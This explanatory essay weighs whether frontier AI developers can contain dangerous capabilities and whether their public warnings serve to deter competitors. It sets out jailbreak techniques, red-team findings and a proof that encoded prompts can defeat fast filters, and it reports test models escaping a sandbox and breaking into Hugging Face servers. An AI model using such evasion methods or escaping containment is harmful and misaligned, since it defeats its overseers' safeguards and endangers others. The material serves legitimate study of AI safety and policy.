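# AI Guardrails and Public Warnings: Can Developers Contain Dangerous Capabilities, and Do They Use Fear to Slow Others?

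## The argument and its premises

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are also among the most vocal in warning about them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes its rival, Claude, and Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2023 the chief executives of all three signed an open letter that called AI a threat to human existence. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of the same three firms called for limits on AI within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for binding legislation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a cap on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

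Observers interpreted the statements in opposite ways. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios, took them more or less at face value. In their reading, the builders do not trust themselves or each other to control what they are making in an unregulated race. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping competitors out.

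A harsher suspicion combines the two reactions: that the companies know they cannot contain what their models can do, and dwell on frightening risks to discourage others from building the same thing.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and other data. The models can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

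A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause grave harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Such capabilities are fairly new. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, testing teams judged earlier leading models too weak to cause extreme harm, until Anthropic concluded that such harm had become possible. Some critics thought the tests were too limited to show even that the earlier models were too weak.

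A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop a model's dangerous capabilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and reserve some abilities for approved users. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on testing for severe risks and guarding against them.

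Guardrails have two jobs. A misuse guardrail is meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. Containment means keeping a model that acts on its own within the systems and tasks its developer has given it, for example by testing it in a sealed-off computer environment called a sandbox. A company may be good at one and poor at the other, so anyone who claims that developers "cannot contain" their models has to specify which job the developers are failing at.

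A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its guardrails should block, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as part of a novel. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone, including to remove its guardrails. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute among technology leaders over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Open-weight models are therefore central to that dispute, and their makers are among the outsiders whom the leading companies are accused of scaring off.

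### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers cannot build guardrails that contain the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.
2. The developers know this.
3. They stress frightening risks in public.
4. Such warnings discourage outsiders from building similar systems.
5. The developers issue the warnings for that reason.

The practice that the fifth premise alleges is strategic deterrence: warning of danger in order to discourage others from building similar systems.

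The first premise can be read in three ways, depending on what "cannot" means. A developer may have failed to build a guardrail that it could easily have built. It may have tried hard and found present methods too weak. Or no one may be able to build one, at least for machines far more intelligent than people. Altman and Brockman come close to this third reading when they write, in the memo that OpenAI published on 30 November, that even a perfectly aligned future AI, meaning one whose goals match its makers' intentions, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They make a weaker claim about present models, which is that monitoring has become more difficult as capability has risen.

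Strictly, the second premise depends on the first, since nobody can know something false, but a sincere belief would serve the argument almost as well. The companies' own statements are relevant to what they believe. *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Brockman told a New York conference in the summer of 2026 that engineers do not always know everything their models can do. That makes guardrails harder to design, but saying so is far from conceding that they must fail. Amodei rejects the premise outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he believes developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. However, VandeHei and Allen cite earlier Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic see no safe way to release their most powerful internal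 models. The claim that "they know it" may therefore be true of some people in a company but not of the person who runs it.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, but the risks have changed over the years. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* contrasts Altman's talk of existential risk in 2023 with more recent warnings about lost jobs and insecure software. This change matters for the fourth premise. Rivals have some reason to think twice before copying a model that might slip out of its makers' control, but a warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs is closer to a prediction that it will sell well.

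Warnings could discourage outsiders in several ways. They might directly persuade would-be developers to give up. They might persuade legislators to require licences, audits and tests that a large firm can afford but a start-up cannot. They might also persuade investors and suppliers of computing power to back whichever company looks safest, as Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Critics usually have the effects on law or money in mind, and few, if any, claim that warnings directly persuade developers to give up.

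### Protective and self-interested versions

The fifth premise does not specify why a company would want to discourage others. In the protective version of the argument, the company warns that it cannot contain the technology, so nobody should rush to copy it. In the self-interested version, the company wants to keep its lead and cites danger because that is a respectable reason to give.

A worried company has reason to care what its rivals do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, describes how, when speed confers a decisive advantage, a firm that cuts back on safety gains market position at its competitors' expense, and they then feel pressure to cut back too. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer. A developer in that position could sincerely want fewer or slower entrants without believing that it alone deserves to build frontier models.

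The protective version needs the first two premises, or at least an honest belief in the first. The self-interested version can hold without them, because a firm with excellent guardrails, or with a model that was never dangerous, could still profit from frightening off competitors.

The self-interested version is hard to reconcile with the first two premises. A firm that wants to be among the few that governments trust with a technology has to argue that it can handle that technology. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* similarly accuses the industry of using future risks to argue that only the makers of these systems can harness them. Admitting that the guardrails do not work would undermine that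 argument. Anyone who holds all five premises in their self-interested form therefore has to explain how companies use their inability to control AI to argue that they should be entrusted with it. The most plausible explanation is that companies claim their guardrails are imperfect but a newcomer's would be worse, which is a weaker claim than the first premise.

The companies' stated position doesn't fully match either version. Amodei calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They ask for limits that would bind the whole industry, including themselves. Amodei also says he plans to make the industry safer by setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He says this works better if Anthropic is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Someone who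 believes this will see little conflict between protecting the public and protecting Anthropic's lead, and an outsider will find it hard to tell from Amodei's conduct which he is doing.

### Motive and effect

Whether warnings slow other developers does not depend on why companies issue them. Even a sincere warning can entrench the company that gives it and harm smaller rivals, if the resulting rules suit that company. Evidence that a company gains from a rule therefore does little to show that it sought the rule for gain. A warning meant to slow competitors can also fail, or even attract more of them by publicizing how powerful the technology is.

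Some critics make this separation themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection would hold even if Amodei were completely honest. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, condemns the firms whether or not they believe their warnings. He argues that if they do not, they are exploiting the anxiety of millions for the benefit of a few shareholders, and he finds their conduct just as monstrous if they do.

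Claims about effects also face the difficulty of showing causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, analyses a related charge, that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. It examines whether each effect that critics allege occurs and, separately, whether talk of existential risk causes it. For example, technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but the paper traces their prominence to the power and resources they already had. The fourth premise needs the same scrutiny. Warnings may have deterred some of the many organisations that do not build frontier models, but others could never have afforded the computers.

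### Who asserts which part

Those most concerned with the first premise tend to show little interest in whether the companies are driving off rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called this a warning shot against making models any smarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standard Anthropic wants others to match is woefully inadequate.

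Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press, in a report that the Los Angeles Times carried, that AI is advancing faster than companies can control. He also attributes the companies' warnings to a desire to weaken the political will that might otherwise restrain them. That is nearly the reverse of the fifth premise, since the companies would be talking about danger to avoid being restrained themselves.

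The accusation of self-interest comes from different people and goes back at least to 2023. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation that year argued that fear gave the incumbents an opportunity, since licences would hamper small and open-source competitors. Sacks has since become the accusation's best-known advocate. According to Fortune (2026), he maintains that the leading laboratories want complicated safety rules that only they could follow. Yann LeCun, a French AI pioneer, has made a similar argument, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. The Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines* quotes John Thickstun of Cornell University, who regards OpenAI's warnings since 2019 as a bid for investment and privileged regulatory status.

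Other critics allege motives unrelated to deterring competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, sees the warnings as marketing ahead of a stock market listing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military use. Huang has more recently claimed that AI fears serve to generate cybersecurity business. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that he has a financial interest too, because fewer restrictions on AI mean more chips sold. Erik Gordon, a business professor consulted by Axios, thinks Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine optimist. A pessimist with shares in an AI company could likewise be both self-interested and sincere.

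No prominent critic appears to have stated all five premises together. The closest is a *New York Post* report from September 2026. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) summarises the report, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026), from the partisan website RedState, quotes it at some length. The *Post*'s sources in the technology industry said OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold incidents like the Hugging Face break-in to bring on regulation that would lock out future competition. One of them, Akhil Verghese, the founder of an AI software company, said the models had followed their instructions, without adequate guardrails or containment. Another, Abhi Kumar of the company Voice AI, blamed OpenAI for building the sandbox badly and leaving the agents unmonitored.

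The report thus links failed containment to a motive to exclude others, but it changes the first premise. A badly built sandbox is evidence of carelessness, and a careless company could do better next time. The *Post*'s sources also played down the danger, whereas the five-premise argument assumes it is real. Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern connects failure and rhetoric differently in Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. He argues that saying a model "went rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

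Amodei has called the idea that he wants to control the whole industry an "outrageous lie", in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). An Anthropic spokesperson points out that the company has asked for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson cites that company's pause in training its most advanced models. The companies' most thorough defender on this point is the blogger Scott Alexander, who does not work for them. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) rejects the hype, distraction and regulatory capture theories.

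## What an effective guardrail would have to do

The claim that developers cannot contain dangerous capabilities is hard to test without specifying what containment would require. No guardrail stops every harmful request and lets every harmless one through, so developers combine several, and one may catch what another misses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that world leaders requested in 2023, calls this "defence in depth".

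### The layers

The innermost layer is the model itself. Developers have people rate a model's answers and adjust its parameters until it tends to decline dangerous requests. They also attack it with known jailbreaks and train it to resist them. This training changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an unusual prompt can still draw that knowledge out. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code or in languages scarce in the training data, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but developers can train against a new one only after someone has found it.

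Classifiers work outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which one classifier checks each request and another checks the request together with the answer. Either can block the exchange and log it. According to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, Anthropic builds its classifiers by writing rules about permitted and forbidden content, then generating artificial training examples from those rules. But a classifier must infer intent from the text, and a request to find the flaws in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief. Anthropic has tried to set the boundary in advance by publishing a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are and are not supposed to prevent.

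When a classifier flags a request, the developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, which without safeguards would have the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a model the company held back from the public. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" at first triggered a downgrade. Users lose less from a weaker answer than from a refusal, so routing lets a developer set its classifier more cautiously. But routing doesn't stop dangerous requests that the classifier misses, and it is only as safe as the weaker model. Developers can also use it for other purposes. Anthropic first planned to secretly degrade answers for people who seemed to be developing frontier models, then switched to openly routing their requests after an outcry.

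Monitoring accounts can catch patterns that no single message reveals. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Monitoring is weak against an attacker who succeeds before a pattern has formed or who spreads a project across several companies' models.

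Restricted access limits who can use a model's dangerous abilities. A developer might reserve its model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted security teams, whose daily work would constantly set off a strict classifier. Vetting cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and it keeps useful abilities from honest people who do not qualify.

These measures depend on the model staying on the developer's computers, so developers also have to protect its weights, or trained parameters, against thieves ranging from amateur hackers to states. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. They cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect securing buildings and hardware supply chains to take years. Even perfect security would not prevent misuse by ordinary customers.

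Isolation is meant to contain models that act on their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the barriers around its models in training: sandboxes that limit a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models search for ways out. Isolation works best when a model doesn't need outside access, and it must be loosened once a customer wants an agent to send email or edit files.

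After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity and report possible problems to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors, and the wider security work has significantly delayed OpenAI's research.

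### When the weights leave the developer's servers

Classifiers, routing, account monitoring and access restrictions all run on the developer's servers, separately from the model. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run the model on another machine without these safeguards. Refusal training remains in the copied weights, but a user can undo it by training the model further on examples of compliance. The developer cannot recall the weights, and if the developer later releases a fix for a weakness, it reaches only those who choose to install it.

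A guardrail is harder to undo if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this approach capability limitation. It includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data and "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose specific abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although it may also remove useful knowledge.

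Developers of open-weight models therefore cannot meet a safety standard that assumes they control the servers, no matter how careful they are, and a law that imposed such a standard would exclude them.

### Four measures of effectiveness

The simplest measure of a guardrail is the share of harmful requests it stops, but that share depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can mislead. A model may refuse at first and then comply as a user gradually changes the context.

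A second measure is the effort an expert needs to get past the guardrail. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay a red team to attack its safeguards by working through a set of harmful requests. The developer then plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the hours spent. Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on the weakest model, while testers found none on the two strongest after spending more than $14,200.

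The third measure is false positives, the harmless requests that a guardrail blocks. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two measures. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 expert-written attacks, pairs each attack with a harmless request and reports scores for both. Developers sometimes deliberately accept more false positives. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that Anthropic widened its safety margin in July 2026 to block some plainly benign uses.

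The fourth measure is the harm that remains, relative to what the model could do without guardrails. A jailbreak that yields a vague answer matters less than one that unlocks the model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum. The rating's most important component runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak scores 3 if it makes the model about as capable as one without safeguards, and 0 if the attacker gains nothing beyond what existing tools offer. As those tools improve, a jailbreak that rates highly in 2026 could rate 0 in 2028 without becoming any less powerful.

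### A worked example

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Suppose also that its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one in a hundred blocked conversations is malicious, so anyone reviewing them by hand would spend nearly all their time on innocent people. Tightening the classifier to catch 99% of attackers would stop four more of them, but if that raised the false positive rate to 1%, it would also block another 90,000 harmless conversations.

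If an attacker made 14 independent tries, each with a 95% chance of failing, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.95^14, or about 49%. The attacker would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once.

Bans lower an attacker's odds considerably. If each blocked try carries a 50% chance of a ban, each try has a 5% chance of success, a 47.5% chance of ending in a ban, and a 47.5% chance of letting the attacker try again. The chance of success before a ban is then 5 ÷ (5 + 47.5), or about 9.5% per account. An attacker who can open seven accounts is back to roughly even odds, which is why identity checks matter. The same rule would also ban some 5,000 harmless users a day, so a company would have to suspend and warn people first, which gives attackers more tries.

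Several of these assumptions fail in practice. Tries are not independent. A blocked prompt will usually fail again if repeated, while a jailbreak that works once tends to keep working, for anyone who knows it, until the developer fixes the flaw. Persistence may also weaken a guardrail. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that testers at the start-up Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Adding a second classifier that also missed 5% would cut the misses to 0.25% only if its mistakes were independent of the first's.

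The example also assumes that an attacker needs only one success, but a serious project needs many answers. Collecting ten answers at a 5% success rate would take 200 tries on average, while an attacker with a universal jailbreak might need little more than ten. False positives fall mostly on people such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse. The example sets the number of malicious conversations at 100, but a real company can't know this number because it can count only the ones it detects.

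These rates are plausible. Dark Reading reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, an early version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals by less than one percentage point and computing costs by nearly 24%. If the rise in refusals was close to a full point, there would be up to ten times as many false positives as in the example.

### Why the standard rises, and how a developer argues that it has met it

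Five misses a day might be tolerable if the worst a model can produce is a crude phishing email, but would hardly be tolerable if it can guide someone through making a pathogen. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage a success causes. If a new model makes a successful attempt ten times as damaging, guardrails have to cut the chance of success to a tenth just to keep expected harm the same.

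Companies write this into their policies as thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, when only the developer's staff use it.

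A developer can use a safety case to support the claim that its safeguards are sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical fields, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard. The simplest safety case is that the model is incapable of serious harm. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue that its mitigations control the danger.

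Clymer and colleagues show how such an argument might go. They compare the risk with the guarded model to the risk with no AI assistant, and call the difference uplift. Guardrails reduce uplift by taking up attackers' time. If an attacker can make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With guardrails, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion, estimated from the red team's results. The attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and Clymer and colleagues assume that many attackers will have given up by then.

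The developer keeps testing after release, and promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk nears an agreed limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears without warning and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough. That result depends on the simulation's settings, and Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a sound case of this kind would not apply to a well-funded state laboratory.

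OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. Less than two months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it was hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Comparison with competitors' models

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a world without AI assistants or the company's own previous model. Companies have also begun to use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to this comparison in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as of October 2025. This comparison could allow a company to relax its guardrails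 after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

The justification is that strict guardrails on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise concludes that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within reach. Under its policy, OpenAI would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer and acknowledge the change publicly.

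Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify what a competitor's model can do or how well its owner guards it. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using a poorly guarded model, and an attacker might combine two models to do what neither could do alone. They worry most that one careless company could lead others to lower their standards, or that each company could accept a small increase in risk until the total was large. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

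Under this comparison, a poorly guarded newcomer weakens the case for everyone else's guardrails, so a safety-minded company has another reason to want fewer such newcomers.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

The strongest theoretical support for the view that guardrails must fail comes from cryptography. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that checks prompts before they reach it. The filter has to run faster than the model, because otherwise the developer might as well train a trustworthy model from scratch instead.

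Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A harmless prompt can be worded in many ways, and the attacker chooses a wording that encodes a puzzle containing a harmful request. The model decodes the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If such puzzles exist, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, no fast filter can protect this model. A related proof covers filters on answers, and holds even for some filters with more computing time than the model.

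The proof shows that some models would defeat every such filter, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. Their conclusion also applies only to filters outside the model. It does not cover monitors that read the model's internal computations, although Bengio and colleagues judge current ones unreliable.

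Defenders of guardrails can accept the proof but deny that it settles much. According to Clymer and colleagues, a misuse guardrail works if getting past it takes longer than most attackers will persist, or long enough for the developer to notice and fix the gap. An attack that must exist in principle may still take months to find, and the proof does not cover bans and identity checks, which are not filters. The first premise of the five-premise argument therefore has to show that developers cannot make misuse slow and difficult enough, not just that guardrails are imperfect.

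That reply is weaker when a few answers are enough to cause harm or when the harm follows within hours, a case that Clymer and colleagues leave open. It also applies poorly to containment. An AI agent looking for a way out of a sandbox will not give up as a lone novice might, and it can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for one. Delaying the agent helps only if someone is watching and can stop the run before it escapes.

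## How well guardrails against misuse have held

Much of the public evidence on misuse guardrails comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. Its staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI tells the companies what it finds, but it cannot make them fix the problems.

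### AISI's tests

By late 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first public summary of the results, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked.

Companies give the Institute's red team access to a model, in some cases before release. The testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the company's policies forbid. They measure how long an expert takes to find an attack that works on a large share of such requests. They also check the quality of the answers, since a jailbreak that made them much worse would be of little use. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

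AISI's best-known figure compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The later system was harder to break but still vulnerable, which matches the headline of UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

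Seven hours is still less than a long working day for one skilled person. Clymer and colleagues' standard is that safeguards should outlast most attackers. Seven hours might be enough against a lone novice but would hardly delay a well-organised group. The figure also comes from a single pair of systems, which AISI does not name, and covers biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. It measures only whether the model complies, and a novice might not be able to use the answer.

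Guardrails against other kinds of misuse are often much easier to get past. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful purposes. Companies build some classifiers to catch only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. AISI also found malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

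Safeguards vary about as widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the start-up Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifiers that monitor it have not improved as well.

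This evidence is mixed on the first premise, that developers cannot build guardrails that contain dangerous capabilities. Guardrails improve when a company invests in them, but not automatically as models improve.

AISI's 2026 results are mostly about hacking. The New York Times reported in May that the institute's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to provide hacking tips. The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety report on the model, appears to describe the same attack. The attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the fix because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured version. OpenAI says the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate set of outside tests.

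For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks that testers reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

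Attackers and defenders both improved over this period, so six hours in 2026 is not directly comparable to seven hours in 2025. The stakes had also risen. By May 2026 the Institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

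AISI counts Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, programs trained on written rules about forbidden content, among the strongest defences in use. People spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break them, and only one attack fully succeeded. That result is consistent with the sharp fall in successful jailbreaks that Anthropic measured in its own 2025 tests.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against these classifiers without inside access. AISI believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against them. The attack also defeated one of OpenAI's classifiers. AISI develops such attacks so that companies can prepare before criminals think of them.

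The result makes the 3,700 hours less reassuring. Hours of human work are a good measure of an attacker's effort only if the attack needs a human. Once someone has automated the search, an attacker needs computing power and time to run the program. However, a company may notice an automated search more easily if it sends many suspicious requests from the same accounts. That would make account monitoring and bans more important and the classifier itself less important.

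Anthropic put its next major set of safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Before the launch in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break them. No tester found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

### An outside comparison of four models

Most developers report on their safeguards by comparing a new model with their previous one, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's model is safer than another's. FAR.AI tried to fix this by running the same attacks on four models. It broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

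Breaking the guardrails on Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $58, or $24 for the guardrails against hacking alone. Breaking those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack.

FAR.AI emphasises that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. It concludes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." If that is right, Grok and Gemini illustrate the least charitable reading of the first premise, in which a developer failed to build a guardrail it could have built, and are not evidence that no developer could build one.

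Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He said Google tests its models extensively for severe misuse and protects them in several layers. His point about severity is reasonable, but a jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's definition of universal is unlikely to be trivial.

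The two strong results also need qualifying. AISI reportedly found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, though OpenAI had fixed those particular attacks before release. FAR.AI's automated toolkit imitates an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it says that on some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A model can therefore resist an extensive search through known techniques and still be jailbroken by a few skilled people within hours.

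Tests like these measure what an attacker could do. FAR.AI says people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop ways of breaking into computers. This doesn't show how many of those people had to get past a guardrail first.

### OpenAI's figures for Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for hacking. It needed stronger safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI has published a good deal about how these safeguards perform, and most of the available figures are its own.

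OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement looks even larger in biology, where Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts in the most severe category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These tests cover the model without the classifiers that would normally protect it.

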